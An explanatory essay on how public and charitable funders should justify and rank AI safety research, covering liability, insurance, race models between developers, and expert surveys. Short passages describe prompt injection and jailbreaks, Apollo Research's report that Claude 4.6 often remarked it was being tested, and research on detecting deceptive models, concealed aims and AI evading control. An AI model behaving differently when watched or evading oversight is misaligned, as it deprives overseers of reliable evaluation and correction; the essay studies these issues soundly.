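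Courts can make a company pay for harm to strangers, but they can't collect more than the company owns. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it could cause more harm than it can pay for. For example, a company with $10 billion in assets might have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $100 billion accident. The expected loss is $100 million a year, but the company can lose at most $10 billion, so its share of the expected loss is $10 million a year. Halving the chance of an accident would be worth $50 million a year to society but only $5 million to the company. If the necessary work costs $20 million a year, the company won't do it.

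The larger the accident, the more AI developers would be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages. In 2025 Trout judged that a $20 billion claim could bankrupt several AI start-ups, though perhaps not Anthropic, and would not bankrupt large companies such as Google and Microsoft. According to thezvi, Anthropic held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June 2026, so it could now pay such a claim easily. But a pandemic that killed a million people would cost $10 trillion at $10 million a life, about 76 times what Anthropic held, and nobody would be left to sue after human extinction.

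### What customers and investors pay for

The objection is strongest for failures that customers notice. Made-up answers, for example, discourage banks and other cautious businesses from using AI for important work. Trout argues that solving this problem would give a company a large advantage over its rivals, so developers surely put considerable effort into it already.

Anthropic's prospectus gives further reasons for a company to pay for safety work. It warns that Anthropic may have to withdraw, retrain or modify models after safety incidents "at significant expense", according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. Finding a fault before release can therefore save money. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September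 2026. These customers can switch to a rival if Claude keeps failing.

Other kinds of customer exert less pressure. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a paper from a Washington think tank that drew on dozens of interviews, compares four markets:

- businesses, which tend to avoid risk and so ask for safe products;
- governments, which do the same;
- consumers, who often know less about the risks than the seller and may not bear the cost when something goes wrong;
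- the developers themselves, who use AI inside their own companies, where outsiders can see little of what happens.

The paper doesn't estimate how much more any of these customers would pay for safety. Commercial pressure to make AI safe is weak for the systems developers use internally, because no outside customer buys them or can refuse to renew a contract for them. This matters because developers increasingly use AI to build AI. thezvi reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.

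Customers sometimes pay to prevent harm to strangers if the strangers could sue them. For example, a model that reproduces a copyrighted text harms the text's author, who may have no dealings with the developer. Business customers worried that they would be sued over such copying, and Microsoft, OpenAI and Adobe promised to defend them.

Investors put hundreds of millions of dollars a year into AI safety companies, which shows that they expect businesses to pay for products such as security and testing. A start-up can sell a bank a test of the bank's own AI agent, but it would struggle to sell anyone a small reduction in pandemic risk, because each buyer would get only a tiny part of the benefit.

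A company may still pass up safety work that would pay for itself if the same computing power would earn more elsewhere. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic told investors in the draft prospectus that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers, and that the company needs a steady stream of new models to stay competitive. Anthropic did, however, delay training a powerful new model over security concerns, the newspaper reported from the public filing.

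Trout argues that companies neglect rare catastrophes in particular, citing reports of rushed tests for dangerous capabilities and OpenAI's disbanding of the team that worked on controlling superhuman AI. The argument also relies on a survey in which about 70% of machine-learning experts wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. When the examples of such research included everyday problems such as biased decisions, the same share wanted a higher priority, but fewer answered "much more". This difference gives the argument some support, but the wording of the question could explain it, and a survey of opinions doesn't measure what companies spend. A company can also disband a team and move its work elsewhere.

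### Liability and insurance

Companies that expect to pay large damages in lawsuits have a financial reason to prevent harm, even when their customers would not pay them to prevent it. Several US states sued OpenAI in October 2026 over harm they attribute to ChatGPT. But a lawsuit needs an identifiable victim and a defendant with enough money, so it works poorly for harms spread thinly over millions of people and for disasters that would bankrupt the developer.

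Compulsory insurance could give companies more reason to prevent accidents that would bankrupt them. The company with $10 billion in assets would have to pay at least $100 million a year to insure fully against its 1 in 1,000 chance of a $100 billion accident. Halving that risk would save it $50 million a year in premiums, as long as the insurer could check the improvement. The $20 million programme it rejected earlier would then pay for itself. The company wouldn't buy this insurance voluntarily, because most of it covers losses that the company would never have to pay.

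Insurers can also fund research. American car insurers jointly paid for an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well cars protect people in a crash. A few large insurers could agree to share the cost far more easily than hundreds of millions of drivers could.

The AI insurance market is still far from this. Munich Re, Chubb and several start-ups sell AI insurance, but according to Trout, who works for one of those start-ups, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, their products in 2025 covered only small and medium accidents to customers. Insurance policies typically exclude catastrophic risks. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic told investors that any single insurer, and possibly the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

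Insurers avoid covering failures that hit many customers at once because doing so requires far more money in reserve. If an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $10 million to an AI failure, $100 million in annual premiums covers the claims in an average year. But if the companies all use the same model and fail together, the insurer also needs $10 billion available for the year that happens.

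Insurance can also make accidents more likely, because a company that no longer bears its losses has less reason to be careful. Trout therefore proposes a narrow requirement that the leading developers insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual, an insurer they own together. The model is the American nuclear industry. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, operators realised that one company's accident could ruin the reputation of all the others, so they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. Their mutual insurer requires membership of the institute and uses the inspections to set premiums.

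Trout acknowledges that the example has limits. Nuclear operators already had liability insurance from another insurer before Three Mile Island, and it didn't prevent the accident. The industry's own inspectors could also rely on the threat that federal regulators would revoke a plant's licence.

### How rival developers divide computing power

Economists have studied the trade-off between safety and speed with models in which several developers compete. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let each company buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety:

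p = B·Xp^β

s = A·Xs^α·p^(−θ)

where

- p is the performance of the company's AI, and s is the odds that the company doesn't cause a disaster;
- Xp and Xs are the computing power it spends on performance and on safety;
- A and B set how productive that spending is, and α and β set how quickly the results grow with it;
- θ is how much harder safety becomes as performance improves.

A company's chance of winning the market is its share of the companies' total performance. The winner gets a prize unless there is a disaster, in which case every company suffers a loss. Each company picks the amounts that are best for itself given what its rivals do.

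The objection to public money is most plausible when θ is low or negative. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars. Few people would buy one unless it was safe as well as capable, so a company that wants to win that market has to make its cars safe. When θ is high, spending on performance makes a disaster more likely unless spending on safety rises even faster.

θ also determines whether cheaper computing power helps. If a company multiplies both kinds of spending by c, its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of c^(α − θβ). With α and β both at 0.5 and θ at 0.5, doubling the spending improves the odds by 19%. With θ at 1.5, it worsens them by 16%. When the companies are identical, cheaper computing power makes them safer only if θ is below α/β. A government that gave every developer free computing power to encourage safety could therefore raise the risk.

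Subsidising one company can also backfire. A small subsidy may just intensify the race, whereas a very large one makes a disaster extremely unlikely, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured company can concentrate on safety. Subsidising a company that takes safety much more seriously than its rivals usually helps, but if it is only somewhat more cautious, the subsidy often reduces safety. One of the quantities that matter here is θ, which nobody has measured for advanced AI. Jensen and colleagues note that there is far less research on how safety improves with computing power than on how performance does.

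In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn also find that each company spends a larger share of its resources on speed as more companies join the race. Above a certain number, companies keep racing even though they expect to lose from the arrival of human-level AI. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that dropping out wouldn't protect them from a catastrophe caused by a rival, so they may as well try to win. Giving each company more resources lowers the risk of catastrophe when there are few competitors and raises it when there are many. A publicly funded project that put safety first could lead private companies to be more careful and change how they spend their own money.

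*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that competing companies may release AI too early to gain the advantage of being first, especially when their technologies are similar. They may also delay release too long so that they can learn from a rival's experiments.

The most detailed numbers come from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) by Li Gan, the economist whose model of a single regulated developer gave the estimates of research productivity discussed earlier. The paper puts three companies into the same scenario, an 18-month race with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Each company always devotes 5% of its computing power to safety and chooses how much to spend on making its AI more capable.

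1. Waiting a month costs a company 0.25% of its expected prize, because later profits are worth less.
2. A catastrophe would hit all three companies, but each counts only its own third of the harm. If nothing else mattered, it would wait whenever a month's delay lowered the total hazard by more than 3 × 0.25%, or 0.0075. (The hazard is the monthly danger added up over the whole period, and a total of 1.39 means a 75% chance of catastrophe.)
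3. At full speed, a month's delay lowers the hazard by 0.083, eleven times as much. The companies race anyway because a company that waits is less likely to win the prize.

If the companies followed a common rule that was best for all three, development would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 4.1%. If they kept racing but each had to use 25% of its computing power for safety, the chance would fall only to 53.6%. On these assumptions, extra safety research reduces the risk far less than an agreement to slow down, whoever pays for the research.

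Gan chose the strength of competition that makes the model reproduce the assumed 18-month race; he didn't measure how strongly competition drives real companies. The result therefore shows how strong competition would have to be to explain such a race. If the race at full speed took less than about 13 months, no strength of competition would reproduce the 18 months.

Real companies do seem reluctant to slow down alone. By thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. In September 2026 six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan expects the race to continue as before, because the accord does not change how much each company gains from speeding up.

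Companies could agree to pause without a government. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh study two profit-seeking companies that can each speed up or pause at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Two evenly matched companies may both pause while their AI is only somewhat ahead of what safety research can handle, and race if it gets too far ahead. But an all-out race can remain stable even when safety research advances almost as fast as AI can, so paying for faster safety research doesn't guarantee that companies will wait for it.

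*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment on how people behave under this pressure in a simplified race. Participants who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. They weren't running AI companies, where boards, regulators and customers would also influence the decision.

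Extra safety research can take computing power away from serving customers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers a single developer that spends 50% of its computing power on capability research, 5% on safety and 45% on serving customers. If a regulator lets customers lose up to 11.5% of the value of their services over 18 months, the developer can raise the safety share to 14.8% by cutting the customers' share to 35.2%. Customers lose 22% of their computing power but only 11.5% of the value, because they give up the least valuable uses first. If the developer does more of the extra safety work early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in a less dangerous scenario.

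The computing power could also come from capability research, but that would delay better models. Gan finds that taking it from customers does less harm if they would receive more than 63.5% of the computing power once development is finished, because they would then lose a lot from a delay. Below that share, some should come from capability research too.

The developer in this model has no profits to protect. It does what the regulator requires, and rivals only limit how long it may delay. A real company that gave its customers 22% less computing power could lose them to a competitor, while most of the benefit of a lower risk would go to people who pay it nothing. The market is therefore unlikely to fund this work, even though the loss to customers is modest compared with the reduction in risk.

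### Research that every developer can use

Some research is hard for a company to profit from, even when it prevents only ordinary failures that customers notice. Suppose a $50 million project would find a way to make all AI agents more reliable, and the result would be worth $30 million to each of five developers, or $150 million in total. If rivals can copy the result, a developer that pays for the project alone loses $20 million. All five would gain by paying $10 million each, but each would gain more if the other four paid. A single company that served the whole market would receive the full $150 million, so it would fund the project itself.

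Trout thinks companies have too little reason to fund a good deal of AI safety research. They have paid to refine methods they already use, such as training models on people's ratings of their answers. They have less reason to pay for more exploratory work, which includes methods for using AI systems that nobody fully trusts, tests for dangerous capabilities, and attempts to understand what happens inside a model. The costs of this work come first, the results are uncertain, and rivals can read about them. Economists usually justify public research grants on the same grounds. Trout doesn't estimate how much research goes unfunded, and developers do pay for some of this work, so the argument supports some public funding without showing how much.

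Shared tests and standards have the same problem, and they also need some independence from developers, because a developer that designs its own test has a reason to choose one its product will pass. A test is most useful to buyers if every developer takes it. A common test could also make companies compete harder on reliability, because customers could compare their products. In that case, public money for the test would increase private spending on reliability instead of replacing it.

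A funder can account for this by estimating each grant's additionality, which is how much it adds beyond what would have happened anyway. Suppose fixing errors in one company's product brings $5 of benefit per dollar of work, but the company would have done 90% of the work without the grant. A dollar of grant money then brings only 50 cents of benefit. If a shared test brings $3 of benefit per dollar of work, and 40% of the work would have happened without the grant, a dollar of grant money brings $1.80.

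The value of a grant also depends on how the company uses the money it saves. If a $10 million grant replaces $9 million of the company's own safety spending, and the company moves that $9 million into capability research, the funder has mostly paid to speed up capability research. But funding safety work that the company would have done two years later still has some value, since the grant brings two extra years of benefit.

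Governments, unlike charities, can change what companies find profitable. CNAS recommends that they clarify by law who is liable for AI incidents, require developers to report severe risks from internal use, support a market in AI insurance, and demand safety in the products they buy. If such measures work, companies will pay to prevent more of the harm to strangers, and grants for that purpose will add less. Grants for basic research and shared tests would still be useful, because even a liable company would prefer that a rival pay for the research that prevents accidents.

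## How each justification ranks research projects

After excluding work that companies would do anyway, a public or charitable funder still has to rank the remaining projects. The order can reverse depending on whether the funder wants to prevent catastrophe or improve everyday reliability.

### Two projects

Suppose two projects cost the same. Project A makes AI agents less prone to error. It cuts the $20 billion annual cost of AI incidents by 5% and takes 0.001 percentage points off the chance of a catastrophe that kills every American. Project B develops a way to detect when an AI system is evading human control. It prevents no ordinary incidents, but it takes 0.01 percentage points off the chance of the catastrophe.

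If each life is valued at $10 million, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, so a 0.001-percentage-point cut in the risk of all of them dying is worth $34 billion.

| | Incidents avoided | Catastrophe risk removed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | $1 billion | $34 billion | $35 billion |
| Project B | $0 | $340 billion | $340 billion |

When all benefits are counted, B is worth almost ten times as much as A, and 97% of A's value comes from its small effect on the catastrophe. When only incidents are counted, A is worth $1 billion and B is worth nothing. If each project cost $10 billion, a funder who accepted the catastrophe estimates would pay for both, while a funder who counted only incidents would pay for neither.

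A sceptic might divide both catastrophe estimates by some number k. In billions of dollars, A is then worth 1 + 34/k and B is worth 340/k. The two are equal when k is 306, so B is worth more unless the estimates are about 300 times too high. Experts disagree on that scale. The worried and sceptical groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration differed about 170-fold on the probability of catastrophe, and Gan and Jones differ more than a thousandfold on how much risk a dollar removes.

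The threshold of 300 also depends on the example's assumptions. If the catastrophe would kill only a tenth of Americans, B loses its lead once the estimates are 31 times too high. The threshold is also 31 if everyone would die but A's savings last for ten years instead of one. With both changes, it falls to three.

This assumes that the sceptic doubts both catastrophe estimates equally. A funder who accepts the danger but suspects that B's method won't work would discount only B's estimate, and a tenfold discount would put A ahead. That funder could therefore choose the project that reduces everyday errors despite being very worried about AI.

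### Severity, timing, measurability and neglect

Severity affects how much reliability is enough. Hendrycks and Mazeika, two machine-learning researchers, count reliability in "nines" in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022). A system that succeeds with probability p has

k = −log10(1 − p)

nines, so a 90% success rate is one nine and 99.99% is four. Most products have a level that is good enough, and a funder can stop when the next nine would cost more than the failures it prevents. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that no level is good enough for a system that could cause an existential catastrophe, since a single failure is permanent. In their simple model, each extra nine makes the catastrophe ten times rarer, so civilisation lasts ten times as long on average.

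That result holds only if the improvement lasts forever. Over a single century, going from two nines to three removes 0.9 percentage points of risk, and going from three to four removes only 0.09. A funder who counts only the coming decades faces diminishing returns on preventing catastrophes, as with everyday failures, although each catastrophe prevented is worth vastly more.

Timing matters more for a one-off danger than for a recurring loss. Suppose a project that would save $1 billion a year takes seven years instead of two. The delay costs $5 billion, but the project still saves $1 billion in every later year. If the project instead guards against a single danger that arrives in five years, it is worthless if it takes seven.

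The safety methods a worried funder prefers depend partly on when they expect a catastrophe. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's plan for avoiding severe harm from AI. They think powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, so they concentrate on safeguards that developers can quickly add to existing training methods. Other approaches might give stronger theoretical guarantees but may not be ready in time. A funder who expects the danger in 2060 has more reason to pay for them.

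The results of work on ordinary failures are easier to measure, since researchers who study catastrophes can only measure substitutes, such as whether a model can carry out steps in making a weapon. A foundation that insists on measured results will tend to choose work on ordinary failures over work on catastrophes, regardless of which has the higher expected value.

Even a good safety measurement can mislead, because more capable models often score better on it. Hendrycks and Mazeika give the example of anomaly detection, which means noticing inputs unlike those a model was trained on. Image models that classify ordinary pictures more accurately are usually better at this too. Researchers should therefore show that their method improves safety by more than the gain in general ability would alone. If the goal is everyday reliability, a more capable model that makes fewer mistakes is a better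 product, but if the goal is to prevent catastrophe, the extra ability could be harmful because it may bring dangerous systems closer.

Both kinds of funder consider neglect, but they find it in different problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika expect researchers to neglect problems that involve rare disasters, harm to outsiders, or the far future, and problems that other scientists don't consider respectable. Few of these problems attract commercial demand. Neglected reliability work, such as developing common tests, is more likely to have ordinary but widely shared benefits.

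In 2022 Hendrycks and Mazeika turned these ideas into a questionnaire of 15 questions, the X-Risk Sheet, which researchers could fill in about their own papers. It asks for:

- a future scenario in which the research could prevent a sudden, large-scale loss of life;
- a way in which the research could hasten dangerous capabilities;
- whether the method would make a system less useful, so that competing companies would be tempted to drop it;
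- whether the research advances general goals such as helpfulness, informativeness or reasoning.

A researcher working on factual errors would have to answer yes to the last question, which counts against the project on this sheet, but the same answer would help an application to a funder who cares about adoption.

Hendrycks and Mazeika also gave 12 research problems one to three points each for importance, neglect and tractability. Honesty and an aversion to seeking power got three points for both importance and neglect. Resistance to deliberately misleading inputs got three for importance but only one for neglect. Using machine learning for cyber defence got two for importance and three for both neglect and tractability. They called the scores rough estimates that would change, and the neglect scores in particular date from when the field was much smaller.

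### How the main areas compare

The table rates how directly each area of research helps prevent catastrophe and improve everyday reliability. These ratings are judgements, and they don't account for what companies already fund.

| Area | Catastrophe case | Reliability case |
|---|---|---|
| Factual errors | Low, possibly negative | High |
| Resistance to manipulated inputs | Medium | High |
| Interpretability | High if it can reveal hidden aims | Medium |
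| Tests for dangerous capabilities | High | Low |
| Detecting deceptive behaviour | High | Medium |
| Alignment theory | Very uncertain | Very low |
| Incident reporting | Medium | High |
| Biological defence | High | None |
| Cyber defence | High | Medium |

The two justifications differ most clearly in how they rank research on factual errors. Hendrycks and Mazeika divide truthfulness into accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right) and honesty. Accuracy is part of general ability, so they advise safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty instead. A hospital that wants to use AI needs all three, but accuracy most of all.

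*Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* (Carchidi, 2026), written for the New Lines Institute, a foreign-policy think tank, bases its research programme almost entirely on reliability. Carchidi argues that machine learning cannot enter settings where failures injure people until it guarantees both accuracy and consistency. Carchidi therefore recommends that the US government coordinate $1.5 billion of investment over five years in neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and logic. A further $80 million to $100 million would fund a research institute, and two working groups would develop ways to measure whether such systems are ready for use. None of the recommendations concerns deception or dangerous capabilities.

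The programme's value depends on whether neural networks alone will stay too unreliable for hospitals and power stations. If ordinary progress makes them dependable enough, most of the $1.5 billion will have gone to an alternative that few people need.

Making models resist manipulated inputs helps with both everyday reliability and preventing catastrophe, but the two goals involve different attacks. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or email, and an agent that reads it obeys them. Businesses worry about this because it can make their own agents act against them. A jailbreak is a request worded so that a model ignores its safeguards, and it matters most for catastrophe if the model could help someone make a pathogen. Research that stops one attack may do little against the other.

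*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which came out of an international conference, treats prompt injection and biological weapons separately. It places defences against prompt injection under agents in the economy, where unreliability is a leading obstacle to adoption. For biological weapons, it gives more attention to models that anyone can download. Users can remove the safeguards from those models, so the priority is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, which is currently the hardest protection to undo.

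Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside a model. A bank might use their methods to find out why a model rejected a loan application, and the explanation has to satisfy a customer or a court. Someone who fears a loss of control wants to know whether a model is concealing its aims, so the method has to work even on a model that behaves well in every conversation. Success at explaining loan decisions would not show that a method can detect concealed aims.

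Tests for dangerous capabilities improve safety only if a developer responds to a bad result by adding safeguards or delaying a release. Shah and colleagues write that staff at Google DeepMind first work out what a criminal would need from a model, then set tasks that require those abilities, and prepare safeguards for when a model's scores approach a threshold. An office that uses AI to draft contracts gains almost nothing from testing whether the model can help someone make nerve agents.

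Deceptive behaviour has become a practical problem for testers. The 2026 Singapore Consensus reports that the evaluation group Apollo Research found that Anthropic's Claude 4.6 often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that its tests could not provide reliable evidence about the model's alignment. A reliability funder has some reason to care about this too, because a model that is more careful when it recognises a test will fail less often in testing than it does for customers.

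Alignment theory includes questions such as how people could supervise a system far more capable than themselves, and how a rational agent should reason about a world it is part of. This research would be hard to defend as a way to reduce next year's outages. As a way to prevent catastrophe, its value could be very high or close to zero, depending on whether it produces a usable method before dangerous systems exist.

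People on both sides could support incident reporting, but the two justifications call for different reports. For everyday reliability, the most useful system would collect many small failures from hospitals, banks and software companies, with the cost of each. For catastrophe, the most useful reports are about near misses inside AI developers, where new systems run before anyone else sees them. The FRONTIER Act of July 2026, a bill that Fist and colleagues discuss, would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and state whether internal use was involved.

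There are few reports of either kind. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay on how governments should treat AI, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the AI Incident Database takes its entries from news stories, so it contains what journalists choose to cover. Researchers still know very little about how criminals use AI.

The reliability case doesn't support spending on biological defence, because a terrorist's pathogen isn't an AI malfunction. That spending may still be worthwhile without any argument about AI. Fist and colleagues propose spending $80 million a year on an early-warning system that would look for new pathogens in travellers, wastewater and hospital patients. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, the system would cover its cost by preventing eight deaths a year, which it might do in ordinary outbreaks alone.

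The catastrophe case for biological defence is stronger if AI helps attackers more than defenders. Fist and colleagues think it does, because attackers mainly lack information and practical know-how, which AI can supply, while defenders are limited by factories and physical equipment, which AI improves more slowly.

AI can help cybersecurity defenders directly. Fist and colleagues support the Great Refactor, a proposal to use AI to translate hundreds of millions of lines of important open-source code into Rust, a programming language that rules out whole classes of security flaws. This would protect against criminals, hostile governments, and a company's own AI agent if it started breaking into systems. It would not stop an agent from deleting a database it has permission to delete.

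### What experts rank highest

The most detailed ranking comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical work on AI reliability and security, and 53 responded between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents chose the fields they knew and said how far they agreed, from 1 to 5, with two statements about each area:

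- Importance: solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage.
- Tractability: an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average scores and ranked the 76 areas that had at least three ratings on each. These are some of the results:

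| Area | Rank | Importance | Tractability | Importance ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 2 | 4.67 | 4.33 | 3 |
| Tests for deception, scheming and persuasion | 3 | 4.75 | 4.25 | 4 |
| Monitoring of AI agents | 4 | 4.67 | 4.22 | 9 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 13 | 4.38 | 4.00 | 8 |
| Measuring a model's uncertainty | 35 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 4 |
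| Defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections | 51 | 3.75 | 3.25 | 4 |
| Decision theory and rational agency | 53 | 3.70 | 3.20 | 10 |
| Analysis of features and circuits inside models | 60 | 3.43 | 3.17 | 7 |
| Resistance to small changes in inputs | 65 | 3.25 | 3.00 | 4 |

This ranking looks much more like the one from the catastrophe case. Six of the top ten areas are about better tests for dangerous capabilities. Most of the areas closest to everyday reliability rank in the middle or lower, and general theory of machine learning comes last. Alignment theory also ranks low, which fits the two-year limit. Interpretability appears at both ends of the ranking. Respondents liked attempts to apply it, but they disagreed sharply about the detailed study of a model's components.

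The result depends partly on how O'Brien and colleagues defined importance. A respondent who took "severe harm" to mean a single event would give no credit to research that prevents many small failures, however much harm they do in total. The threshold of 100 deaths is also far below a global catastrophe. An accident the size of an airliner crash would meet it, so a high score doesn't show that the respondent was thinking about extinction.

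The exact ranks are also unreliable. Research on predicting which new abilities appear as models grow came first because all three people who rated its importance gave it a 5. If one of them had given it a 3, it would have come sixth. Most of the people invited had published papers in the areas surveyed, and respondents rated the fields they knew, so some of them probably rated their own work highly. Every area under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy dropped out of the ranking because too few people rated it, so the survey provides no evidence that experts consider those subjects unimportant.

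The ranking was also designed for grants of up to $10 million, so a government with $1 billion should not simply copy it. Respondents gave access control, which means restricting who and what can reach an AI system, an average of 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability. Protecting the supply chain for AI software and hardware scored 4.57 and 3.00. O'Brien and colleagues suggest larger programmes lasting several years for such work.

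*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) followed a conference in April that year with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. It divided research into three groups: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release. The 2026 edition had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. That edition added a fourth group, societal resilience, because growing numbers of malfunctions and cases of misuse had shown that prevention wasn't enough.

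The drafters revised the text over several rounds of comments and tried to record points of broad agreement. They didn't ask participants to rank the priorities or divide a budget between them. The 2026 list covers cyberattacks, biological weapons, child safety, mental health, the reliability of agents and loss of control, so it includes work that supporters of either justification prefer. The list is good evidence that experts in rival companies and countries take all these subjects seriously, but it is little help to a funder choosing between two of them.

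It is more informative about where research isn't the main obstacle. For sexual images of children and AI tools that undress people in photographs, it describes the science as comparatively mature but says that standards, adoption and tamper-resistant safeguards are lacking. It also says existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. If so, better enforcement might reduce ordinary harm more than another research grant would.

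### What researchers have published and governments have funded

Published research leans the other way from the expert survey. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 mainly peer-reviewed papers to find out which risks AI safety researchers work on. They found 2,666 papers by searching two databases on 1 November 2023 for work on AI or machine learning that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They added 117 by following the references of 11 influential works, then removed papers that weren't mainly about AI, didn't give safety as a motive or applied only to one narrow use.

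They sorted the risks into eight types, from the most to the least common:

1. noise and unusual data, which make models misclassify things;
2. a lack of monitoring, including models whose decisions nobody can explain;
3. systems built to the wrong specification;
4. a lack of control, including agents whose goals differ from people's preferences;
5. agents that take unsafe actions while learning;
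6. deliberate attacks on models;
7. conditions that change after training;
8. undesirable behaviour, such as agents that modify themselves or resist correction, and the existential risk from superintelligent AI.

The order suggests that the reliability case describes most of this literature better than the catastrophe case. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues older safety engineering, and that presenting it as a project about extinction could drive away people who do valuable work on current systems. They don't deny that existential risk deserves study.

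The review's method favours this result to some extent. "Robust" is a standard word in statistics for methods that cope with noisy data, so searching for it brings in many papers on such methods. The review also leaves out most preprints, company reports and online forums, where people who worry about catastrophe publish much of their work, and it ends in 2023, before the rapid growth in philanthropic spending. It shows that a lot of reliability research is done under the name of AI safety, but not what share of the field it makes up.

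Government grants also reflect research priorities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* estimated how the US National Science Foundation's computer science directorate divided its AI funding between 2018 and 2022. The directorate is the foundation's main funder of AI research. The analysts found about 1,000 possible AI grants for each year, drew 100 at random, and sorted them by reading their titles and abstracts.

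| Main aim of the grant | Share of AI funding |
|---|---|
| Robustness and safety | about 6% |
| Interpretability | about 2% |
| Fairness | about 2% |
| Privacy | under 1% in 2018, over 6% in 2022 |
| All four together | about 10–15% |

Adding grants that had these subjects as a secondary focus raised the total to about 18%. Most of the rest went to making AI more capable or applying it in other fields. Programmes devoted to trustworthy AI received only about $20 million a year, out of nearly $800 million the whole foundation spent on AI research.

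The estimates for single years are imprecise. In a sample of 100 grants, a 6% share is about six grants of average size, and fewer after the analysts removed grants that weren't about AI. A few large awards could therefore account for part of the rise in privacy research. The analysts also had no category for dangerous capabilities or deception, so they would have counted any such work under "robustness and safety". Still, the figures suggest that concerns about reliability, privacy and fairness guided public funding in those years, as the government's definition of trustworthy AI encouraged.

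The survey, the review and the grant figures describe different people and periods. O'Brien and colleagues asked where an extra $10 million should go, while the other two recorded existing work. An area can be a poor choice for the next grant because it already has many papers, so experts could rank resistance to small changes in inputs 65th without thinking that the earlier research was a mistake.

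### Resilience first or alignment first

Narayanan and Kapoor would give priority to resilience. In phishing, for example, a criminal can use AI to search social media, choose targets at a large company and write each of them a convincing email. Most of these steps look harmless on their own, and a marketer could send a model the same request for a persuasive email. They conclude that training models to refuse such requests will either block legitimate uses or fail to stop determined criminals. They would therefore put the main defences at later stages of the attack, in email filters, browsers, operating systems and staff training. For biological weapons, the main checks would be on purchases of materials and equipment.

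Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to rely on these outside defences if an AI system itself has harmful aims. They think organisations will notice most such systems early, because a system has to perform well on minor tasks before anyone gives it important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignores traffic laws, its owners will shut it down long before they would let it run a factory. They regard deception as an important engineering problem that developers can handle, since developers can inspect their own models and use other AI systems to help.

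They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could settle the question. They compare it to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further observations resolved the uncertainty. This is an argument for some alignment research, because a study that showed whether the danger was real would be valuable to both sides.

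Narayanan and Kapoor group measures for resilience into four kinds:

- protecting institutions such as the free press and fair labour markets;
- building capacity, for example through research on AI risks and more technical experts in government;
- specific defences, such as early-warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers;
- spreading AI widely, for example through open models, so that defenders have it too.

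They think people with very different views of AI could agree on everything except the spread of open models, which might make a superintelligent system harder to control. They doubt governments can find a sensible compromise on that question, but consider compromise healthy in research funding. A government has to decide whether to allow a powerful open model, whereas a funder can pay for studies of both criminals' use of AI and deceptive models.

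In Google DeepMind's agenda, by contrast, Shah and colleagues distinguish four kinds of risk: misuse, in which a person wants to cause harm; misalignment, in which an AI system knowingly acts against its developer's intentions; mistakes, in which the system doesn't realise it is causing harm; and structural risks, which arise from the interaction of many people and systems. Their example of a mistake is an agent running a power grid that overloads a line and burns it out because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance.

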